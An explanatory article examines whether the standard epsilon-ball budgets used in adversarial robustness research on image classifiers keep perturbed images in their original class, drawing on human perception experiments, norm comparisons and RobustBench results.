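# Epsilon-balls and human perception: when a perturbed image stops belonging to its class

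## What an epsilon-ball is and what it is assumed to guarantee

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or frog. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a very small change to a picture, computed using knowledge of the network, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. To measure how well a classifier resists them, researchers let an attacker change each test picture by at most a fixed amount, epsilon, and count how often the classifier still gives the original label.

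The count makes sense only if no permitted change turns the picture into something else. If an attacker could turn a cat into a dog without exceeding epsilon, a classifier that then answered "dog" would be right, but the test would mark it wrong. Epsilon limits the distance between two lists of numbers. Staying within that limit does not by itself guarantee that people, who decide what a picture shows, will still see a cat.

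### Images as lists of numbers

A greyscale image holds one brightness value for each pixel, and a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so 0 is black, 1 is full brightness, and adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004.

Most work on the subject uses three collections of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which researchers commonly crop to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

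The perturbation is the difference between an altered image and its original, value by value. Take an image with only four values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6), and an altered version, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6). The perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its size depends on the norm, that is, on the rule for turning the list into a single number:

- the L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5;
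- the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.

Another perturbation, (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25), also has an L2 length of 0.5, but it changes all four values, and its largest change is only 0.25. Two perturbations can therefore have the same size under one norm and different sizes under another.

### The epsilon-ball

The epsilon-ball around an image x is the set of all images within distance epsilon (ε) of x under a chosen norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as the set of images z, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, for which ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. The ε allowed to an attacker is called the budget.

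The ball is round under the L2 norm, but under L-infinity it is a cube, because each value may move up or down by as much as epsilon whatever the other values do. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings (eight up, eight down, or no change), which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 different images, if we ignore values close to black or white. That is too many to look through one at a time, so finding the classifier's mistakes and checking that a person would still see the original class in each image both require a search.

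### How an attacker searches it

Attackers use the classifier's own gradients. The loss grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class, and its gradient shows, for each value in the image, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, in which the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced the single jump with steps of one brightness level and clipped the result after each step to keep it inside the ball. Its rule for the number of steps gives ten when epsilon is 8 levels.

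Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of this procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual attack. Under L-infinity it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
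4. Project back into the ball: return any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a value with an original brightness of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient stays positive. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection sets it back to 108. The search starts from the original here to keep the example short. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image when they trained their CIFAR-10 network and twenty in their hardest test of it. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. Under the L2 norm, the attacker follows the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation whose length exceeds the budget.

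PGD can miss adversarial examples, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced some of these failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 network, they found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD work again.

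Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the previous ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one needs only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and obtained a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of them. For 13, it was lower by more than 10%.

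### Robust accuracy, certificates and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a model still gives the original label after the strongest attack found within the budget. A stronger attack can only lower it, so it is an upper bound on the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on that share, because it counts only the test images for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's correct answer. If attacks break 300 of 1,000 images and a proof covers 450, the robust accuracy is 70%, the certified robust accuracy is 45%, and the true share is between the two. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true share exactly for epsilon-balls is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for networks with a single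 layer.

A proof establishes more about the network than a failed attack does, but no more about whether the perturbed images still belong to the original class. Both methods assume that the original image's label is correct for every image in the ball.

So does adversarial training, the defence that has held up best. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

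Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels. This teaches the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, which is correct if the class stays the same there.

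In 2017 this produced a network with 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attack tested, and one with 45.8% on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, has tracked progress since 2020. In May 2026, the highest robust accuracies on the package page that Croce and colleagues maintain were 73.71% for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 84.97% for CIFAR-10 under L2, and 59.68% for ImageNet. The network that reached 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network on the same page classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.00%.

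### The usual budgets

All these scores depend on the budget, and most published results use one of a handful of budgets. The table lists these budgets with the greatest L2 length each one permits.

| Images | Values per image | Norm | Budget | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | L-infinity | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
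| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 6.1 |

The RobustBench paper and the package page give the same budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few competitors trained or tested with 0.031 (about 7.9 pixel levels) instead of 8/255, and RobustBench's leaderboard site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks those entries. RobustBench has no leaderboard for MNIST. The MNIST budget of 0.3 goes back to Mądry and colleagues.

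The last column is √n × ε, the largest L2 length a perturbation can have if it changes n values by at most ε each. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, and 55.4 × 8/255 gives 1.74. For ImageNet, √150,528 is about 388, and 388 × 4/255 gives 6.1. An attacker can reach these limits by moving every value by the full ε, which is possible for any ε up to 0.5 because each value has room to move that far in at least one direction.

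An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels if the attacker spreads it evenly over all 3,072 values. It also allows a change of 8 levels in about 254 values, roughly one in twelve, or a change of 127 levels in a single value. Neither this L2 ball nor the 8-level L-infinity ball contains the other, because the L-infinity ball includes perturbations with three and a half times the L2 length, and the L2 ball allows changes to single values far larger than 8 levels.

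Comparisons of L2 lengths between datasets need care for the same reason. The ImageNet budget allows a larger L2 length than the CIFAR-10 budget (6.1 against 1.74), even though it permits only half the change to each value, because the ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. Dividing an L2 length by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change per value, which is easier to compare but also ignores where in the picture the change falls.

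### How the budgets became conventional

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any value. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they proposed this limit to encourage perceptual similarity between the original and the altered image. They described their best-known perturbation, which made a network misclassify a photograph, as "imperceptibly small". In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner described epsilon in the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be undetectable.

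None of this determines how large the budget should be. Early experiments on ImageNet used budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% across that range. Since attacks worked about equally well at any of these budgets, attackers had no technical reason to prefer 8 levels.

Mądry and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8 in their experiments, and these numbers lasted even though the paper gives no argument for those particular values. They wanted the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity, took the L-infinity ball as a natural version of it, and named fuller notions of similarity as an important direction for future research. They also released their networks and invited others to attack them. Croce and colleagues report that it became common practice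 to try new attacks on the public networks from that paper and from one other group. Anyone who wants to compare a new result with an old one has to use the old budget, which is enough by itself to keep a number in use.

In 2020 RobustBench fixed the CIFAR-10 budgets for its leaderboard, and it later did the same for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took the budgets from the literature, where, they write, researchers chose them "such that the true label should stay the same". Carlini and Wagner had given a different justification for epsilon, which was that nobody can detect the change. The CIFAR-10 figure remained 8/255 even though the justification changed.

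### Not noticing a change, and not seeing another class

Researchers can assume either of two things about a perturbation within the budget. One is that people do not notice it. *Parseval Networks* (2017), which proposes a way of training more robust networks, includes in its definition the requirement that the altered image be nearly indistinguishable from the original to a human annotator. The other is that people still assign the altered image to its original class, whether or not they notice the change.

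Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, compares two definitions of an adversarial image. Let f be the classifier, g an oracle that always returns the true class, and x′ an altered version of an image x. In the usual definition, x′ is adversarial when its distance from x is less than ε and f classifies it wrongly. In the broader definition, which he prefers, there is no limit on distance, and x′ is adversarial when g(x′) = g(x) but f(x′) ≠ g(x). The altered image can therefore look very different from the original, as long as its true class stays the same. He quotes Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who studied adversarial examples for people, as saying that the definition never required imperceptibility. If it did, adversarial examples for people would be impossible, since changing what someone calls a picture means changing what they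 perceive.

The two thresholds differ because they come from different tasks. A viewer comparing two pictures needs only one visible discrepancy, such as a little grain in a clear sky, to report a difference, while a viewer naming the animal can disregard the grain. A change that a person cannot detect under given viewing conditions cannot alter that person's answer under those conditions, so the class-change distance (the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign an image to another class) should be no smaller than the smallest change they notice. For many pictures it may be much larger, because people can notice a change and still give the same answer. Neither threshold is sharp. Borji draws accuracy as a curve that falls gradually as the perturbation grows, so an experimenter has to decide which point on it to report.

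For robust accuracy, only the assumption about class matters. A visible change to a picture of a cat is a fair test if the picture still shows a cat. Borji adds the practical point that someone who tampers with a road sign to mislead a self-driving car does not need to hide the tampering, because there may be nobody there to look. If people cannsee any perturbation within the budget, the class is safe and no further evidence is necessary. But if they can see some of them, whoever set the budget needs separate grounds for thinking that the class survives.

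On MNIST, the epsilon-ball cannot be justified by assuming that the perturbations are invisible. A budget of 0.3 lets an attacker raise a black background to a grey of 0.3, about 76 brightness levels, which is plain to see. The digit arguably remains legible, because black can rise only to 0.3 and white can fall only to 0.7, so white strokes stay brighter than the black background, but this has to be tested on people. It is less clear whether a change of 8/255 is visible in a small photograph, and *RobustBench* and *Parseval Networks* would presumably justify that budget in different ways.

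Some perturbation budgets are too large by any standard. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can tell apart. They mention a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is possible only if the attack was weak. They also remark that MNIST perturbations with an L2 length of 4.5 could confuse even a person. Their own L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits L2 lengths of up to 8.4, but this does not show that it permits confusing digits. An even grey haze and a new pen stroke can have the same L2 length, so the length alone does not determine whether a person would be confused.

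The assumption must also hold for every image in the ball. Adding random noise at the full budget and finding that people still recognise the cat tests only a few of an astronomical number of images, and these are unlikely to include any that people would relabel. Because an attacker chooses the perturbation, a fair test of the assumption has to search the ball for the image that people are most likely to relabel.

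Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network tops the CIFAR-10 table, introduce their subject as robustness to imperceptible perturbations, but estimate that at 8/255 about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. Both claims cannot be true of the same images. The question is how far an image can move before people stop assigning it to its class, and whether that distance falls within the budgets commonly used for digits, small photographs and large ones. Where the distance is within the budget, a robustness score counts some correct answers as errors and some errors as correct answers, so it is unclear what the score measures.

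## When people notice that a picture has been altered

Psychologists have studied the smallest visible change, called the just-noticeable difference, since the nineteenth century. For pictures, it is the smallest change at which a viewer reports that an image differs from the original. Research on adversarial examples mostly did not measure it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with over 100 citations, that used a pixel norm to decide which perturbations were small. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

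### One norm and one threshold

The norms in common use belong to one family. For any p above 0, the p-norm of a perturbation δ with n values is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The L1 and L2 norms are the Lp norm with p = 1 and p = 2. The largest changes count for more as p grows, and L-infinity is the limit as p goes to infinity.

Sen and colleagues turned the assumption behind epsilon-balls into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Under this hypothesis, each picture has its own threshold r, and an average viewer would see a difference exactly when the p-norm of the perturbation is at least r. The value of p is the same for every picture.

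Suppose a viewer watches the same picture change in several different ways and stops each time at the first visible difference. If an Lp distance measures how noticeable a change is, the resulting images should all lie at the same distance from the original. This prediction can be tested for only one value of p at a time.

The other prediction applies to every p above 0. A perturbation that changes s values by exactly a levels each has a p-norm of a × s^(1/p). For 288 values changed by 10 levels, the norm is 2,880 under L1, about 170 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. The norm does not depend on where the changed values lie or which colours they belong to. Two perturbations with the same s therefore have the same norm at the same scale a, whatever p is, and the hypothesis predicts that viewers will notice both at the same scale. If viewers notice even one such pair at different scales, the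 hypothesis is false for every p above 0.

### Three animals and ten perturbations

The experiment used three ImageNet photographs that earlier papers on adversarial examples had made familiar: a panda, a macaw and a cat. At 299 by 299 pixels, each has 268,203 values. Sen and colleagues altered each picture in ten ways. They built eight of the perturbations by hand, raising each selected value if it was below 128 and lowering it otherwise, always by the same amount:

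- one red value, either at the centre or at a random place;
- 288 red values, either scattered over the picture or around the animal's eyes;
- all three colours of 96 pixels (again 288 values), either scattered or in a central box of 8 by 12 pixels;
- all three colours in a central box of 101 by 101 pixels (30,603 values);
- every value in the picture.

The remaining two came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, both aimed at a standard ImageNet classifier called Inception V3.

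Participants adjusted the perturbation themselves, starting each trial from the original picture. The right arrow key strengthened the perturbation by one step, the left arrow key weakened it, and participants submitted the picture when they thought it had become just noticeably different. Nobody told them what kind of change to expect or how strong the perturbation was, but they could go back to the original. With the eight hand-built perturbations, one step was one brightness level, and anyone who still saw no change after 128 steps could give up.

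Each participant completed 34 trials, four of which were attention checks. In a check, the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became extremely noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only the participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 on all four checks, which left 42 of the 68 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The rule is strict, but it removes people who pressed on without looking and people who reported a change before there was one.

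### What viewers noticed sooner

The table gives the median scale, in brightness levels, at which participants reported a difference. The figure for the macaw is derived below.

| Picture | Altered values | Number | Median scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red, scattered | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red, around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | all colours, 8 by 12 box | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | all colours, 101 by 101 box | 30,603 | 12 |
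| Panda | red, scattered | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all colours, 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | all colours, 101 by 101 box | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Macaw | whole picture | 268,203 | about 8.5 |

The two changes to the cat's red values refute the hypothesis. Both alter 288 values, so at the same scale they have the same size under every p-norm with p above 0. Yet participants noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one at 62. If location made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Colour mattered too. On the panda, participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels, which is also 288 values, at 31.

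L0 counts how many values change and ignores how much they change. As a change to 288 values grew in scale, participants saw nothing at first and then noticed a difference. If they had judged by L0, they would have seen the change at every scale or at none.

Individually, the familiar norms also fail to predict when people notice a change. Under L-infinity, the size of a hand-built perturbation is its scale. In the cat image, participants noticed the small box at 35 levels and the larger one at 12. A threshold of 12 would exclude many changes to the small box that people cannot see, and a threshold of 35 would admit changes to the larger box that they can. Under L1, participants noticed the change to 96 scattered panda pixels at a size of 8,928, but they did not notice the fast gradient sign perturbation until it reached 1,068,581, about 120 times as much.

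In the L2 example, a picture of a macaw, participants noticed the change to the whole picture at a median length of 4,402. Changing all 268,203 values by one level gives a length of √268,203, or about 518, so 4,402 is equivalent to changing every value by about 8.5 levels, just above the CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Participants noticed the PGD perturbation of the same picture at a length of 1,049, or about 2 levels per value. They likely noticed PGD at a shorter length because it adds a grain that varies from pixel to pixel, while the whole-picture change lowers the contrast but leaves smooth areas smooth.

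Altering more values usually made a change easier to see, which is consistent with any p-norm. With the panda picture, however, participants noticed a change to a 101 by 101 box at 6 levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though the latter altered almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

Brightness matters as well. *GreedyFool* (2020), which proposes a method for hiding perturbations, uses a formula in which the visibility threshold at a pixel depends on I, the greatest brightness among that pixel and its eight neighbours:

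- 17 × (1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I is at most 127;
- 3 × (I − 127)/128 + 3, if I is higher.

This formula gives a threshold of 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white, so a change of 8 levels stays hidden only where the surroundings are darker than about level 63. The formula leaves out texture, which *GreedyFool* treats as a separate factor, so it is a rough guide to any one photograph.

### Hidden changes outside the ball and visible ones inside it

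An epsilon-ball can therefore wrongly exclude changes that people do not see and include changes that they do. Sen, Zhu and colleagues give an example of each error for an L-infinity budget of 8 in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later account of the same experiment.

Participants did not notice the small box on the cat until the change reached 35 levels, but Inception V3's output changed from cat to lynx at 20. Between 20 and 34 levels, an attacker could fool the classifier without the typical viewer noticing, and a robustness test with a budget of 8 would not include those images. On the panda, participants noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation at 4 levels, half that budget. A budget below 4 would exclude the visible panda images but also leave out even more of the invisible changes to the cat.

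People can fail to notice some changes that fall outside the epsilon-ball, which matters to anyone worried about undetected attacks. Visible changes inside the ball are a problem for the labels, because we can no longer justify keeping an image's original label by saying that people can't see the change.

These results come from three photographs, and participants could view the original with a few key presses. Both accounts of the experiment acknowledge that a real inspector may never see the original. Someone without it would presumably need a larger change to become suspicious, so the scales in the table are better read as thresholds for careful comparison than for everyday viewing. Comparisons between perturbations of the same picture are less affected, since participants judged them all under the same conditions.

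### Which distance fitted best

No p-norm passed the test, but some came closer than others. For each photograph, Sen and colleagues measured how far every image submitted by participants lay from the original. They divided each distance by the distance between the original and a black image to put the different measures on the same scale. A perfect measure would give the same number for every image submitted for a photograph. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm had the smallest spread.

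The later account used a simpler criterion. For each measure, it took the median distance at which participants noticed each of the ten perturbations and divided the largest of these medians by the smallest. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
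| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network embedding (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

Here the 3-norm fits best for the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity fits best for the panda. Even at the best ratio in the table, one perturbation had to be 11.2 times as large as another before people noticed it.

The panda's ratios help explain why the 3-norm does better than L2. Viewers noticed a change to the whole picture at 9.5 levels and a change to a single red value at about 34.5. Under L2, the whole-picture change measures 9.5 × 518, or about 4,920, which is 143 times the single-value change. Under the 3-norm, it measures 9.5 × 64.5, or about 613, which is only 18 times the single-value change. A higher p gives less weight to the number of altered values, which L2 weights too heavily to match these viewers.

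The single-value figure is uncertain, however, because participants gave up on just over half of those trials and the medians in the table leave them out. As a check, Sen and colleagues also calculated the ratios using the scale by which a quarter of participants had noticed the change, counting those who gave up as never noticing. The ratios became 20.3, 5.7 and 7.6 for the 3-norm and 17.1, 21.6 and 24.2 for L-infinity. The norm that performed best on each photograph stayed the same.

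The more elaborate measures did much worse. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Sen and colleagues applied it to the histogram of each picture's values, which doesn't record where in the picture a change falls. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and was designed to reflect how people judge the quality of compressed images. The embedding is the list of 2,048 numbers in Inception V3's last hidden layer. On the macaw, the median embedding distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. The PGD perturbation was computed to mislead this same network, which may explain the gap.

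A good score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, where 1 means identical. It also reports LPIPS, a distance learned by a neural network, but does not call any of the perturbations imperceptible on the basis of either measure.

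Norms can appear to match human judgments better when the perturbations resemble one another. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 people a source picture with up to 20 altered versions, all from the same search procedure, and asked for the five closest to the source. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice. The five closest by L1 distance differed from it by 1.18, so L1 matched the group less closely than a typical participant did but still got most of the five right. The failures in the panda, macaw and cat experiment are far larger because its perturbations ranged from one red value to the whole picture.

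### Hits and false alarms at the usual budgets

The slider gives a threshold for each perturbation, but not how often people would notice the alterations in the images a robustness test uses. To measure that, researchers mix altered and unaltered pictures and ask viewers which are altered. The hit rate is the share of altered pictures that viewers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures they call altered.

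A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Someone who answers "altered" every time has a hit rate of 100% without having detected anything, but their false-alarm rate is also 100%. Most people are less extreme, but they differ in how sure they want to be before they answer "altered". A cautious viewer has fewer hits and fewer false alarms than a suspicious one who is equally good at seeing alterations.

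In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed viewers 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, viewers identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. With 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. Their overall accuracy was about 70% at 16/255 and about 60% at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing.

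The false-alarm rate of 2% shows that people were very cautious about calling a picture altered, so their hit rate of 42% may understate how well they could see the larger perturbations. Psychologists separate caution from eyesight with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and takes the difference. It is about 1.85 for the 16/255 pictures and 0.88 for the 8/255 pictures. If the normal-curve model holds, viewers with the same d′ of 1.85 who were equally willing to make either mistake would have 18% false alarms and 82% hits, almost twice the observed hit rate, without seeing any better.

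The largest of these studies found much higher detection rates. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online through Prolific. Each person saw ten bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and judged the 50 images one at a time. Participants detected the perturbation more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255, but did poorly at the two smaller budgets. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an attack at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as a true success.

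Four out of five pictures in this study were altered, so a participant who called everything altered would have been right 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka included the unaltered versions for comparison and plot how often people flagged them beside the rates for the four budgets. They also report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations, at 1/255, which suggests that participants weren't flagging pictures indiscriminately. People who rarely flag a picture altered by one level are unlikely to flag an unaltered one much more often, so most of the hits at 8/255 were probably real detections.

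At 8/255, the bird viewers spotted over 80% of the altered pictures, while the other group spotted 27.4%. The bird viewers had an easier task in at least two ways. They saw examples of altered pictures before they began, and they saw each photograph in five versions, which let them compare. The perturbations also differed, and a second study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this matters a great deal. Ten people looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a budget of 16/255. They spotted 84% of the pictures from one method, 54% from another, and 32% and 30% from the other two.

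Those four percentages show which perturbations are easier to see, but not how often people would notice them under ordinary conditions. Participants had to choose exactly 20 of the 40 pictures, believing that half were altered, when all of them were. The four rates therefore had to average 50%, and a picture altered by a less conspicuous method could go unchosen because others looked worse. Because the set contained no unaltered pictures, a false-alarm rate could not be measured either.

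Showing the original and altered pictures together avoids most of this difficulty. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test with 30 pairs of face photographs for each budget. Volunteers failed to identify the altered picture 65% of the time at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255. If they had to choose one picture from each pair, guessing would fail half the time, so they did worse than chance at 4/255, somewhat better at 8/255 and much better at 16/255. The result at 4/255 may be due to the small number of pairs, or to people mistaking the slightly grainier photograph for the original.

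Unaltered photographs can also look suspicious, especially old or heavily compressed ones. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks people to rate how modified both altered and unaltered pictures from the same collection look. It counts an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of the two groups differ by no more than a set tolerance, here 0.2. None of the six attacks it tested on 346 people met this standard. Those attacks change colours or regenerate parts of the picture without limiting how much each pixel changes, so the result doesn't show how often people notice perturbations of 8/255. But the comparison would work equally well for perturbations inside an epsilon-ball.

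People can tell photographs altered at 8/255 from unaltered ones better than chance, and with some attacks they usually can. This evidence comes from large photographs of birds, faces and everyday scenes, but the 8/255 budget is standard for the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10. How visible the same change is in those small pictures also depends on how much the screen enlarges them. Even so, it would be hard to defend 8/255 in general by saying that nobody can see the difference.

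### Noticing a change and naming the picture

None of the detection studies asked people to name what they saw, so their results do not show whether the perturbations changed the class. Fazlija and colleagues define an adversarial example with separate conditions for naming and noticing. The label people most often give must be the same before and after the change, and the altered picture must look no more modified than the originals do.

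Some direct evidence suggests that people can disregard a perturbation when they name a picture. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, found no significant difference in how accurately people categorised pictures with and without adversarial noise, though the noise may have changed activity in the early visual cortex. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. It also used noise designed to fool a neural network rather than people, so it could not rule out that other perturbations of the same size would change a person's answer.

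A change that people don't notice can still influence their answers. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw two altered versions of the same picture, one of which an attacker had pushed towards the class "cat", and had to say which was more cat-like. Neither looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet they chose the version aimed at "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. Tipping a forced choice between two pictures is a much weaker effect than making someone call a vase of flowers a cat.

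A budget of 8/255 sometimes seems to be enough to change what people call a picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), for example, most of the audience took an attacked picture of a house for a road.

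## Why two changes of the same size can differ in whether they change the class

One perturbation can change what a picture shows while another of the same length does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch beside two altered versions, each at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. In one version, a pineapple has replaced the bird. The other is covered in random noise but still shows a goldfinch. The paper does the same with a hermit crab, which becomes a strawberry at an L2 distance of 22.

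An L2 budget that permits the noise also permits the pineapple, and a robustness test would then count "pineapple" as a wrong answer.

### How a pineapple can be as small as faint noise

The L2 norm depends on the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can reach the same norm with large changes to a few values or small changes to many. If a bird fills a 40 by 40 pixel patch of a 224 by 224 picture, it covers 1,600 pixels, or 4,800 values. Changing each value by 0.28 (about 71 brightness levels) gives an L2 norm of √4,800 × 0.28, or about 19.4. This is enough to paint over the bird, especially with something of a similar colour.

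Spreading the same length evenly over all 150,528 values of the picture changes each value by 19.4/388, or about 0.05, which is 13 levels. The picture becomes grainy but still shows a goldfinch.

The patch covers about 1/31 of the picture, so the attacker can change each value in it by √31, or about 5.6, times as much as when the change covers the whole picture. A smaller object allows an even larger change to each value. If the bird filled only 20 by 20 pixels, a change of length 19.4 could shift each value by 0.56, more than half the range from black to white. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem must arise in any collection of images that contains small objects, because a small L2 change is enough to cover the object.

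They call the noise imperceptible, which is probably too strong, since people in the slider experiment by Sen and colleagues noticed a PGD perturbation of about 2 levels per value on the macaw. But the example only requires that the noise not change the class, and nobody would call the noisy goldfinch anything but a goldfinch.

The pineapple example is evidence against judging by length alone whether a picture has kept its class, but not against the usual ImageNet budget. A budget of 4/255 limits the change in each pixel value to 4 levels and the L2 length of the whole change to 6.1, so an attacker couldn't paint this pineapple within it.

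### The class-change distance

Write O(x) for the label that people give to an image x, and ⊥ for the answer "nothing I can label". For an image x with the label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

This is the class-change distance in symbols, where Δ is the perturbation. For the goldfinch under L2, it is at most 19. It may be much less, since ImageNet has many bird classes, and turning a goldfinch into another small bird probably takes a smaller change than turning it into a fruit.

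Any altered picture that people relabel gives an upper limit on ε*(x). Failing to find such a picture proves very little, just as a failed attack does not prove a classifier robust. The search is also harder with people than with a network, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but has to guess which changes will alter what people see and then recruit people to check.

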